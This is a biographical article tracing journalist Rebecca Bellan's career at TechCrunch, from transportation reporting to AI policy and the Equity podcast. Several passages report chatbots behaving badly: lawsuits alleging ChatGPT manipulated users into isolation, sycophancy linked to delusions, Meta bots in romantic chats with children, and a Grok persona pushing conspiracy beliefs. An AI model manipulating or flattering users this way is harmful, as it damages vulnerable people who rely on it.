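# Rebecca Bellan: From Transportation Reporting to Artificial Intelligence Policy at TechCrunch

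## From freelance writing to TechCrunch's transportation desk

Rebecca Bellan is an American journalist from New York who reports for TechCrunch and co-hosts its podcast Equity. She covered transportation there from 2021 until June 2025, when she moved to artificial intelligence. TechCrunch is a technology news site that mainly covers startups, their investors and the business of larger technology companies.

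### Early work

Bellan earned a Bachelor of Science in journalism at Boston University, but much of her early writing was commercial. She wrote an undated profile, *Rebecca Bellan*, for ClearVoice, a platform where companies hire freelance writers. It lists website copy and blog posts, travel writing for the online magazine Matador Network and her own blog, WomanWanders, and food writing for a guide she had helped start in Australia. She called herself a "Content Strategist, Copywriter, Writer" and offered clients press releases and white papers as well as articles. In September 2024 she answered readers' questions in *Office Hours*, a session on Elpha, an online community for women in technology, and said she had also tried marketing, film production and hospitality.

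While working at The Atlantic, Bellan wrote on ClearVoice that she was on the marketing team at Atlantic Re:think, the magazine's studio for advertisers, and had produced sponsored articles and infographics. On Elpha, she said she had been a "branded content writer and publisher's assistant". Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, called her a "content writer" at the magazine, which is compatible with her own descriptions but omits that she worked in marketing.

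Editors and reporters decide what a publication covers, and the people they write about neither pay for an article nor approve it. An advertiser pays for branded content and usually has a say in what it contains, and the publisher's commercial staff produce it. Publishers label this content so that readers can distinguish it from reporting. A writer can learn to interview and to structure a piece in either job, but an outsider can tell little from sponsored work about how the writer would handle a company that did not want the attention.

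In her ClearVoice profile, Bellan separated the sponsor content from "one editorial piece" for CityLab, a site about cities that The Atlantic then owned. She was enthusiastic about the commercial work and wrote that brands were becoming "an integral part of the conversation". Later biographies make this distinction less clearly. *Rebecca Bellan*, a Next Web author page from her time at Forbes, lists The Atlantic alongside Bloomberg CityLab, The Daily Beast and Mother Jones as places that had featured her work, which most readers would take to mean reporting.

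After that first CityLab piece, she freelanced for the site and also wrote for Wired. The Daily Beast described her as a writer on cities, culture and travel. She did much of this work while backpacking and living abroad. In a session on Elpha, she said she had been a freelance writer "for years", and also said she had done freelance reporting for a couple of years before TechCrunch. Presumably the travel writing and copywriting came before the reporting.

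In February 2020, Bellan began writing about social media and technology innovation for the Forbes website. She was one of its many outside contributors, so this was still not a staff job. She was writing for Forbes during the 2020 US presidential election, and recalled that social media became an increasingly political subject while she was covering it.

### The transportation beat

In 2021, TechCrunch hired Bellan as a transportation reporter together with Aria Alamalhodaei, who had been freelancing for California Energy Markets. Bellan was in the job by 10 August, the date of Coffee with Journalist's *Rebecca Bellan, TechCrunch* (2021), a podcast interview about how she worked. According to the programme's notes, she had "held positions" at Forbes, CityLab and The Atlantic, which makes her earlier career sound more settled than it was. She had contributed to Forbes from outside, freelanced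 for CityLab and written for advertisers at The Atlantic. TechCrunch appears to have been her first staff job as a reporter.

When asked on Elpha how she had found her niche, Bellan said that transportation was a passion but that she "sort of fell into this beat". She attributed the passion to growing up in New York, a love of trains and bikes, and a belief that cleaner ways of moving people and goods are essential for both the climate and city economies. Chance probably played a smaller part than her phrase suggests. By her own account, her freelance work had already been drifting towards technology and towards transport and cities, and a transportation job at a technology site combined these subjects. The Next Web was crediting her with a background in "urbanization, policy, and transportation" while she was still at Forbes.

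Bellan's beat covered self-driving cars, electric vehicles, electric aircraft, micromobility (small, light vehicles such as electric scooters and bicycles) and what she called "weird tech". Much of it concerned startups whose products had to work on public streets or in public airspace, where companies depend on regulators and on infrastructure they do not control. She thought founders underestimated this dependence. She told Elpha's readers that companies combining software with real-world operations, such as shared vehicles, often concentrate on the software and forget to ask what could go wrong in the physical world.

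She applied the same test to whole industries in *RSG204* (2022), an interview for The Rideshare Guy's podcast about ride-hailing. It was recorded around the time of TC Sessions: Mobility, a three-day TechCrunch conference in May 2022. She considered electrification crucial but saw practical obstacles. Drivers feared running out of charge, charging infrastructure was lacking, and companies were promising a lot while supply chains remained a problem. She also asked whether the electricity grid could sustain the change. She did not think New Zealand, a car-based society without the economies of scale, was doing much better.

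She most looked forward to the part of the conference on urban air mobility, the plan to carry passengers over cities in small electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. Investors had recently put a great deal of money into it. She asked the industry how it would work out and whether anyone could fit air traffic into cities.

Her articles from late 2024 show how far both subjects had moved. Prowly's *Rebecca Bellan*, an entry in a media database for publicists, lists their headlines and opening lines. She reported that federal regulators had cleared the way for vertical-takeoff aircraft to share US airspace with planes and helicopters, and that the aircraft maker Joby Aviation was selling up to $200 million in shares ahead of a commercial launch planned for 2025. On electrification, she reported that Ford was pausing production of its electric pickup truck for almost two months.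 Mary Barra, the chief executive of General Motors, told an audience at another TechCrunch conference that she had never expected the way a vehicle is powered to become a political issue. This political obstacle was new, since the difficulties Bellan had listed in 2022 were all technical or industrial.

Self-driving vehicles were the most common subject on that list. Eight of the 21 entries concern companies that were developing or deploying them, while only two deal with electric aircraft. Scooters and bicycles hardly appear, apart from a piece on free and discounted rides to the polls. A few entries are not about transport, including one on Factiverse, a Norwegian startup using AI against disinformation. The list covers only a couple of months and is no guide to her whole output, but it fits what Bellan had said that September, that TechCrunch had given her "rope" to follow other interests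 and that she had lately been writing more about AI, social media and antitrust.

### Pitches and investigations

On Elpha, a founder with a technical background told Bellan that she would have expected journalists to find stories "in the wild". Bellan replied that they sometimes did. She had just been to a large event for startups and investors to look for companies to write about, and she regularly took calls from venture capitalists about the businesses they had funded. But most of her introductions to new startups had come through pitches, which are messages from companies or their publicists proposing stories.

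Bellan's investigative stories, by contrast, were "almost never based on pitches", she wrote, although she might go back to a founder who had once pitched her and use that person as a source on a wider topic. This makes sense, since a company is unlikely to propose an investigation of itself. Relying on pitches for startup coverage, however, favors the companies that write the best emails. Bellan acknowledged this, telling the founder that a startup did not need a public relations team and that she avoided talking to publicists whenever possible, but that it was important to get the pitch right.

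Bellan wanted four things from a pitch: what the startup does, how it differs from others, what problem it solves and what the news is. She received dozens a day, and her complaints included vague subject lines, jargon, claims to be "world leading" from companies she had never heard of, minor software updates presented as news, cold calls, and attempts to seem timely by mentioning Earth Day. She had already discussed subject lines and follow-up messages in her Coffee with a Journalist interview three years earlier.

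Some of Bellan's complaints were about accuracy. A reporter may use information given "on background" but may not quote or directly attribute it. Bellan explained that both sides have to agree to this first, but that publicists often declare it without waiting for the reporter to agree. She objected because attribution helps keep a story accurate, and because speaking for the company on the record is a publicist's job. She did accept embargoes, in which a company sends its news early and the reporter agrees to hold it until a set time, which leaves room for interviews. Companies often announce funding rounds this way.

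Bellan had pitched stories to editors as a freelancer. She advised other freelancers to leave breaking news alone and offer features, deep dives and scoops, after checking what the publication had already run on the subject. She said a reader should come away smarter. She also said that TechCrunch wrote more for founders and investors, while The Verge focused more on consumers.

### Cruise and TuSimple

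Bellan's transportation beat went beyond product announcements. In late 2024, in an article listed by Prowly, she reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car subsidiary, would pay a $500,000 fine to the US Department of Justice and had admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

Fifteen months earlier, on 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses companies that carry passengers, had allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to sell driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour (CPUC, 2023). Until then, Cruise could charge for rides without a safety driver only in limited areas of the city and only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, could carry people without a driver but could not charge them. The commission voted 3–1 to approve the change, despite what Quartz reported were safety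 concerns from local officials and community members. Commissioner John Reynolds conceded that the data to compare the cars with human drivers did not yet exist, but said he believed the technology could make roads safer.

Cruise suspended its operations that October after a series of incidents, and its chief executive resigned in November. The fine was small for the car industry. Bellan reported at around the same time that Ford would pay up to $165 million for moving too slowly on a recall of faulty rearview cameras. The admission was more serious than the fine because much of the oversight of driverless cars depends on what their makers disclose. The California commission, for example, had judged the two companies on applications and passenger safety plans that the companies had written themselves.

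She followed TuSimple for longer. Xiaodi Hou and Mo Chen founded the company in 2015 to build self-driving trucks, and in April 2021 it raised more than $1 billion on the US stock market at a valuation of almost $8.5 billion. Bellan's article of 4 January 2022 was ordinary product news about TuSimple's use of a new Nvidia chip in its trucks. That October, the board fired Hou as chief executive, saying it had lost trust in his judgment over the alleged sharing of confidential data with Hydron, a hydrogen truck startup Chen had founded in China. Hou said he would be vindicated. The two founders then removed the board and brought back Cheng Lu, whom Hou had earlier pushed out as chief executive.

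In March 2023 Bellan covered Hou's final departure from the board. Hou said he left because of a disagreement over his pay and because TuSimple was moving from level 4 automation to level 2. A level 4 vehicle drives itself within set conditions and needs no human to take over, while a level 2 vehicle assists a driver who has to watch the road throughout. Such a move would be close to a change of business, because much of the commercial case for self-driving trucks depends on not needing a driver. Lu denied that TuSimple was making this change, said it was still working towards level 4, and accused Hou of poaching employees. That June Bellan wrote about a TuSimple test in China with no human driver in the truck.

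The company announced in December 2023 that it was winding down its US operations, and left the Nasdaq soon afterwards. By late 2024, Bellan reported, Hou had asked a California district court to block a transfer of the company's assets to China. On 19 December she reported that TuSimple had renamed itself CreateAI and given up trucks for animation and video games. Lu expected the new business to break even in 2026 and to cut the cost of producing top-tier games by 70% within five or six years, according to NBC Bay Area's *Chinese self-driving trucking company pivots to generative AI for video games*. Two months after the name change, the company laid off about 100 employees in Guangzhou and told them it was preparing to liquidate its subsidiary there, Feng reported in *CreateAI, once a self-driving star known as TuSimple, cuts 100 people*.

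## The move to artificial intelligence and its regulation

Bellan moved to AI gradually. In September 2024 it was one of several subjects she was taking on alongside transportation. When she advised founders on Elpha that month to look for the reporter whose subject matched their startup, she named "my colleague Devin" for AI. In *TechCrunch’s Bellan moves to AI beat*, Roush (2025) reported on 23 June 2025 that she was now covering AI. He quoted a social media post in which she said she was interested in how people actually use the technology, how governments regulate it and "where the hype cracks".

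By about August 2025, Bellan's entry in Prowly's media database listed ten articles, all about AI and none about transport. Half were about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and four were about politicians or political spending. A list this short mostly reflects one month's news, and that August was a bad month for Meta. But it already included articles on regulation and on chatbots that harm their users, two subjects she kept returning to that autumn.

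She also followed the business side of artificial intelligence, often commenting on the terms of a deal or the timing of an announcement. In September 2025 the data company Databricks committed at least $100 million to OpenAI to build OpenAI's models into its products. Bellan pointed out on the social network Bluesky that Databricks would owe the money even if its customers used the models less than it hoped, although she thought their interest made the commitment less risky. In December OpenAI announced that companies were sending ChatGPT eight times as many messages as a year earlier. She noted that this came a week after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had sent staff a "code red" about competition from Google. These posts shared TechCrunch articles that she may not have written, since she also shared colleagues' work.

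### Chatbots and safeguards

Before Bellan changed jobs, a reader on Elpha asked her what founders do not ask themselves enough. She answered that they should ask how their technology will affect society and other industries. She thought the industry's taste for disruption had done a lot of good and a lot of bad. She wrote that "the difference between medicine and poison is in the dose" and that large technology companies were walking that line. She gave data security and election interference as examples of how a good idea could go wrong.

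Her main example from AI was deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of real people. She hoped they were an unintended consequence of the technology, but she thought companies whose tools let people clone a voice or likeness should build in safeguards from the start, and said they "rarely, if ever" did. That last claim is sweeping, and she gave no examples. Her call for early safeguards is easier to defend, because the maker of a cloning tool can make abuse harder before anyone uses it, while a person whose voice has been copied can usually act only afterwards.

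Much of her later chatbot coverage also concerned companies' decisions about their products. In August 2025 she wrote about leaked Meta rules that had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. She then reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, would investigate the company. Soon afterwards she reported that Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, was investigating whether Meta and the chatbot company Character.AI had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. She also reported that the website for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had exposed the instructions behind several of its personas, including a "crazy conspiracist" that seemed designed to lead users to believe in a secret global cabal.

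In her article on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, experts said that many of the industry's design decisions were likely to fuel "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. Several of the tendencies that worried them were unrelated to a model's underlying capability. If the experts were right, companies could change this behavior without making their chatbots less capable, and it would be harder to excuse as a side effect of progress.

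In November 2025, Bellan and a colleague examined several lawsuits against OpenAI. The families who sued said ChatGPT had used manipulative language to cut users off from people close to them and had become the users' only confidant. According to the colleague's post, which Bellan shared, they studied the chat logs in the lawsuits and interviewed experts to work out how this happened. Chat logs are stronger evidence than a relative's memory of what a user was going through, but plaintiffs' lawyers choose which passages go into a complaint. A few lawsuits also cannot show how common such conversations are among hundreds of millions of users.

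OpenAI had by then introduced parental controls and a system for routing sensitive conversations, with what Bellan described as mixed results. In September 2025, she wrote that when she first tried virtual reality in 2017, she had worried it might become "the new opium of the masses", and that AI had made her more worried.

That month she also followed SB 243, a California bill on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. When it passed the legislature on 11 September, she posted TechCrunch's report that California would be the first state to require operators of these chatbots to adopt safety protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October. Of the laws she followed that year, SB 243 came closest to what she had asked for on Elpha because it requires protections in the product itself, although it covers companion chatbots rather than cloned voices.

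### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's other major AI bills of the period dealt with much larger dangers. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. It would have covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have needed a written safety protocol before training began, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly audit by an outside firm. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size without considering how people used them, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

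There is no confirmed article by Bellan about SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed almost nine months before she moved from the transportation desk to AI. TechCrunch covered the bill closely that August, but Maxwell Zeff wrote about its amendments and OpenAI's opposition, and Devin Coldewey wrote about Musk's support for it. Bellan was taking on some AI stories by then and may have written about the bill.

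Bellan's connection to SB 1047's successor, SB 53, is clearer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, traces the new bill to Newsom's veto of SB 1047. After the veto, Newsom convened experts to work out how the state should regulate frontier models, the largest and most powerful AI systems. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and Li and her two co-leaders said it moved towards the "trust but verify" approach in their report.

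The law applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above the same 10^26 threshold. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) sets out the main requirements. Large developers must publish a framework on their websites explaining how they have incorporated national and international standards and accepted industry best practices. Companies and members of the public can report potential critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply.

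Under the remaining provisions, a new consortium will plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and the Department of Technology will recommend updates to the law every year. Newsom said the law protected communities while letting the industry grow.

An index of bylines credits Bellan with TechCrunch's report on the signing. Her colleague Anthony Ha wrote the site's report on the bill's passage through the legislature. When she shared the signing story the next day, Bellan called it "a huge day for AI policy" and the bill "landmark". "Landmark" was fair, since no US state had previously enacted a law aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. She did not say whether she thought the law would work.

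SB 53 is much milder than the bill Newsom rejected. It does not require a yearly outside audit or a way to shut a model down. It depends heavily on what companies publish about themselves, as California's oversight of driverless cars did when Bellan was covering Cruise. This makes the whistleblower protections important, because an employee may be the only person able to report something a company's framework leaves out.

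### Super PACs

While California was deciding on SB 53, the AI industry was preparing to spend money on elections. Bellan wrote two articles about this in late summer 2025. One was about Leading the Future, a new network of super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates. Bellan reported that the network planned to use donations and digital advertising to promote favorable AI regulation and oppose candidates it thought would stifle the industry. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

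The other article reported that Meta would put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PAC in California. According to Built In's *Meta Launches Super PAC to Influence AI Regulation*, the committee was called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and a month later Meta followed it with a second that would work in state elections more widely. A Republican politician and a Democratic consulting firm were to run the second committee together.

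Bellan's article sensibly emphasized statewide races, including the 2026 election for governor. Newsom had vetoed one AI safety bill and was about to decide on another, and term limits prevented him from running again. A company that wanted to influence later decisions on such bills therefore had good reason to care who replaced him.

Her articles described the groups' plans, which had their first major test in New York. In November 2025 Leading the Future announced that it would oppose Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York bill that, like SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. He lost the primary to Micah Lasher in June 2026.

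Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the apparent success of the industry's money. Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and its attacks helped make him nationally known. The group defeated Bores, the candidate it most opposed, but the winner, Lasher, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Other candidates may still have become wary of being targeted.

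Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that the group had $31 million left for the congressional elections in November. It also found that candidates were not yet clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

### The dispute over state laws

The industry also sought federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Preemption would let Congress replace rules such as SB 53 with a single national standard or with very little regulation. In 2025 a group of Republican senators tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate rejected the moratorium.

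Supporters of preemption argue that a single federal standard would be less costly and more consistent than separate state laws. A model available in one state is usually available in all of them, and President Donald Trump said that no company could be expected to "get 50 Approvals" each time it wanted to do something. Supporters of state laws reply that there is no national standard to replace them. When Newsom signed SB 53, the California Governor's Office said the state was filling a gap left by the federal government's failure to act.

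In a TechCrunch article of 28 November 2025, Bellan explained why the campaign against state laws had accelerated and what a federal standard might look like. The article's summary presented the dispute as one over who gets to set the rules, with consumers caught in between. It left out that many of those who wanted the federal government to decide also wanted fewer rules.

On 8 December Trump said he would sign an order imposing "ONE RULE" for AI. Bellan shared TechCrunch's story, whose headline mentioned opposition from both parties, and commented that the order read like "a big middle finger" to the many Republicans who opposed preemption. Her comment was opinion, in language that would be out of place in a news report, and it is the bluntest political remark among her posts from that autumn. She objected to how Trump was treating his own party, but did not say in the post whether states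 or Congress should regulate AI.

She was right that Republicans were divided. The Next Web (2026) described a Republican legislator whose modest state bill on frontier developers, with penalties capped at $1 million, met strong resistance from the White House. He said that defending states' rights was especially important when his own party was in power, because it showed the principle was not partisan.

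Trump signed the order on 11 December, three days after her post. It set up a task force in the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in federal court, on the grounds that they unconstitutionally burden trade between states or that federal law already overrides them. A law such as SB 53 remains in force unless a court rules against it, so the order was less direct than the headline she had shared, which described it as "blocking state AI laws".

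The order also directed the Department of Commerce to explore withholding federal broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, which Ha covered for TechCrunch. In the first half of 2026, 29 states enacted AI laws. Tech Policy Press thought the federal campaign might have reduced the number of states passing such laws but had not dramatically reduced the number of laws.

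Bellan was still covering AI policy as the dispute continued. Her speaker profile for HumanX, an AI conference in San Francisco in April 2026, listed policy, the business of AI and emerging trends among her subjects. However, her last confirmed article on AI policy is the November 2025 rundown.

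## Hosting the Equity podcast

In 2026, Bellan continued to cover AI policy on *Equity*, TechCrunch's podcast about the business of startups, which she has co-hosted since May 2024. The show comes out twice a week and had reached 754 episodes by mid-May 2026. On Wednesdays, a TechCrunch reporter usually interviews a founder or investor for about half an hour, and on Fridays, several reporters discuss the week's funding rounds, acquisitions and other news. When Bellan joined, there was also a short Monday edition, in which one reporter usually presented most of the news. TechCrunch seems to have dropped it later that summer.

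### Joining the show

An April 2024 listing for TechCrunch's *Equity* named Alex Wilhelm and Mary Ann Azevedo as the hosts, and a May listing named none. Azevedo then introduced Bellan, Becca Szkutak and Haje Kamps as her new co-hosts in a Friday episode. The four discussed a promise large technology companies had made on 21 May to develop AI safely, which included a possible "kill switch" for their models. An archive of the show lists the episode without a date, but it almost certainly came out on 24 May. Bellan had already presented part of that week's Monday edition.

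She had already appeared on the show the previous November, when she joined Wilhelm to discuss the first big legal cases against the technology giants. Late in 2023 she had traveled from New Zealand to report on Australian startups, and TechCrunch replayed her interviews with two Australian venture capitalists in her first week as co-host.

By September 2024 Bellan described herself on Elpha as a co-host of Equity. She also wrote TechCrunch's morning newsletter. The other hosts changed several times. Kirsten Korosec, the site's transportation editor, and Devin Coldewey, who covered AI, were regulars by summer 2024, and Max Zeff and Anthony Ha joined Korosec for most of the Friday discussions in spring 2025. In 2026 Rephonic, a podcast database, listed the hosts as Bellan, Ha, Korosec and Sean O'Kane.

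Bellan now mostly does interviews for the show. Between mid-January and the end of April 2026, the show released at least 14 of her interviews, while TechCrunch named her as a host of only two Friday discussions.

TechCrunch publishes a description with each episode to attract listeners. The description usually gives the guest's main claims and sometimes the question Bellan started from, but it seldom quotes her. A provocative line could come from the guest, Bellan or a producer, so the descriptions are a much more reliable guide to what she covered than to what she thinks.

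### News episodes in 2024

Bellan hosted the Monday edition on 24 June 2024. That morning the European Commission had accused Apple of breaking the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places extra duties on the largest technology platforms. The Commission had named six companies as "gatekeepers" under the law in 2023, and Apple was the first to face a charge.

She then reported that X still had a problem with verified bots, which had recently targeted TechCrunch's writers, including her. A verified badge once meant that the company had checked a user's identity, but X now sells it with a subscription, so it is weak evidence that an account belongs to a real person. According to TechCrunch, the experience left the team wondering whether X's competitors would build safer platforms with fewer bots. Bellan had seen the problem first-hand, but her case did not show how common it was.

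Four weeks later she covered the CrowdStrike outage, in which a security company's faulty software update hit about 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. According to an archive of TechCrunch's *Equity*, her topics included the vulnerability of critical infrastructure and whether governments might need to regulate monopolies that provide essential services. The episode was 11 minutes long and also covered Kamala Harris's views on technology, Nvidia's plans for a chip it could legally sell in China, and the former parent company of the Russian search engine Yandex, so she could only introduce each subject.

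The Friday discussions allowed more argument. In early August, after Meta's AI assistant denied that anyone had tried to assassinate Donald Trump, Bellan asked Coldewey whether AI companies should block questions on sensitive topics until they had solved hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). She also asked whether they should stop users from making deepfakes of certain famous people, particularly in an election year. Coldewey said yes to both, but thought it would probably be harder than it sounded. Bellan had posed these as questions, but a month later on Elpha she argued much the same thing herself, saying that companies should build in safeguards from the start.

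She also brought her transportation reporting to the show. At the end of August she discussed her scoop about Fluid Truck, a commercial vehicle rental startup that had apparently ousted its two sibling co-founders. In September she and her co-hosts talked about TuSimple's turn from self-driving trucks to animation and video games, three months before she reported its name change. Many shareholders opposed the plan, and the hosts asked what would happen to the $450 million the company had meant to spend on trucks.

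### Interviews and discussions on AI regulation

Bellan discussed technology and government on TechCrunch's *Equity* podcast before she moved to the AI beat in June 2025. On 28 May she interviewed Daniel Weiner, who runs the elections and government program at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. They discussed how SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril had used insider networks to win large defense contracts, and what this meant for startups trying to compete. A week later she talked to Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, about export controls on AI, among other subjects.

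She also interviewed Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a think tank that studies the social effects of AI and the concentration of power in the technology industry. Their report *Artificial Power* rejected the idea that AI companies are too big to fail, and argued that they were spending billions on computing infrastructure, often with government support, despite shaky business models and little public accountability. The notice on the institute's site, *What's the real cost of chasing AGI?*, sets out this argument but includes none of Bellan's questions, so it doesn't show how hard she pressed her guests.

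Equity covered SB 53 the week Newsom signed it, in TechCrunch's *California just drew the blueprint for AI safety regulation with SB 53*. The guest was Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI, and one subject was whether "transparency without liability" was enough to keep AI safe. TechCrunch did not name the interviewer in its description, and it may not have been Bellan.

Bellan interviewed Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, for an Equity episode released on 27 February 2026 in place of the usual Friday news. Bores lost his primary four months later. Bellan had already written about Leading the Future, which was attacking Bores by the time of the interview, so she knew his opponents' side as well.

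Much of the conversation was about money and the law itself. TechCrunch put the super PAC's funds at $125 million and said Anthropic had given $20 million to the side that supported regulation. The broadest question was whether AI rules would resemble those for finance and biotechnology, or whether governments would leave the industry largely alone until it had done the damage, as they had with social media. Bores said he next planned bills on disclosing training data and on content provenance (recording where a piece of media came from), as well as a national AI framework with 43 points.

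TechCrunch's description favored Bores. It presented him as a legislator taking a "middle road" between people who fear AI and people who want to build it as fast as possible, which his opponents would have disputed. It also called the RAISE Act "first-of-its-kind", although SB 53 had become law almost three months earlier. The wording may not be Bellan's. Three weeks before Bores's appearance, another TechCrunch editor, Julie Bort, had talked on the show with a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a backer of the super PAC, but they discussed investing in AI infrastructure.

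Bellan returned to regulation in a discussion with Ha and O'Kane on Friday, 19 June. The US government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. According to TechCrunch, Amazon researchers had allegedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Cybersecurity researchers signed an open letter calling the decision dangerous, and Anthropic said that other models had the same weakness.

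The hosts asked whether the ban reflected a real security concern or was another episode in Anthropic's quarrel with the Trump administration. They also discussed what it meant for developers who had built products on Anthropic's models, and why it might accidentally help the company. The ban was a forceful step for an administration that had spent the winter trying to stop states from regulating AI. TechCrunch's description does not separate the three hosts' opinions, so Bellan's is unclear.

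### Interviews with executives and investors

Most of Bellan's guests in 2026 had something to sell, which is hard to avoid on a podcast about startups. On 28 January she interviewed Greg Martin of Rainmaker Securities, which arranges trades in the shares of private companies. SpaceX had just completed a tender offer, which let existing shareholders sell at a set price and valued the company at $800 billion. It was preparing to list on the stock market, perhaps at $1.5 trillion.

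One question was why SpaceX now planned to go public, after saying it would wait until its rockets were flying to Mars regularly. Another was how much of the valuation depended on Elon Musk himself. Martin thought the company was ready but would probably not go ahead if the market collapsed. His firm benefits from enthusiasm for such shares, so listeners had reason to be careful with his account of demand. As he expected, SpaceX went public on 12 June, at a valuation of about $2 trillion.

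On 18 March, Bellan interviewed Arena's co-founders, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, about a conflict of interest. Arena runs a public leaderboard that ranks AI models, largely by asking people to compare the models' answers. A high rank can help a company raise money and attract attention. Arena had taken money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models it ranks, and Bellan wanted to know how the co-founders could stay neutral.

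They answered that Arena had "structural neutrality" and that companies could not game its leaderboard the way they could game a fixed test. The second claim needed some scrutiny, because Equity's other hosts had discussed allegations in May 2025 that major companies were gaming the leaderboard. The question of independence took up about two and a half minutes of the 26-minute episode, according to TechCrunch's chapter list. That is short for the most important question about the company, although a later chapter covers fraud and abuse.

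In April TechCrunch released her interviews with the heads of two AI video companies that were moving into world models, AI systems that learn how an environment behaves and can predict what will happen in it. TechCrunch's *Kate Clark*, an Apple Podcasts page that lists Equity episodes, describes both interviews. Amit Jain of Luma AI, whom she had interviewed earlier in the year at Web Summit in Qatar, said that most companies building world models were getting them completely wrong, and that AI would not kill creative jobs. In an episode of 29 April, Cristóbal Valenzuela of Runway explained how his company's approach differed from Google's. He also thought that technology had never been the real constraint on filmmaking.

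The interview with Valenzuela also covered AI companions, a subject closer to Bellan's reporting on chatbots. Runway was developing characters that respond in real time, and Valenzuela rejected the idea that AI companions were "inherently dystopian". Bellan's work on the ChatGPT lawsuits the previous autumn had given her plenty to ask him about, but the episode description gives only his side. The chapter title "Why 'AI slop' fears miss the point" also appears to reflect his argument rather than hers.

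Over two years, Bellan repeatedly discussed whether AI was worth what companies were spending on it. In July 2024 she told listeners that investors had put more than $35.5 billion into AI startups in six months, while the businesses expected to buy the technology still wanted proof that it would improve their revenue. That September she asked Alok Sama, a former SoftBank executive, about AI investments that seemed circular and how to tell when a bubble was about to burst. In August 2025 Mark Cuban told her that almost nobody, including the heads of the largest US companies, knew how to integrate AI into a business.

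Sridhar Ramaswamy, the chief executive of the data company Snowflake, was more optimistic in the episode of 8 April 2026. He said that the era of chatbots was ending and that AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions, would replace them. Snowflake was reorganizing to sell such agents, so his prediction also promoted its business. But according to the chapter list, about 11 of the episode's 27 minutes covered less comfortable subjects, including why companies' AI trials fail, layoffs and the effect of AI on jobs.

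On 17 June, Bellan interviewed Tiffany Luck, a partner at the venture capital firm NEA, as companies were beginning to face the cost of their AI use. Earlier in the year, chief executives had encouraged their staff to use AI as much as possible. Uber had since reportedly spent its annual AI budget in a few months, and some companies had cut employees' access to Claude. Luck still thought AI was creating value at every level of the industry, and she and Bellan discussed startups that help companies work out whether their AI spending is paying off.
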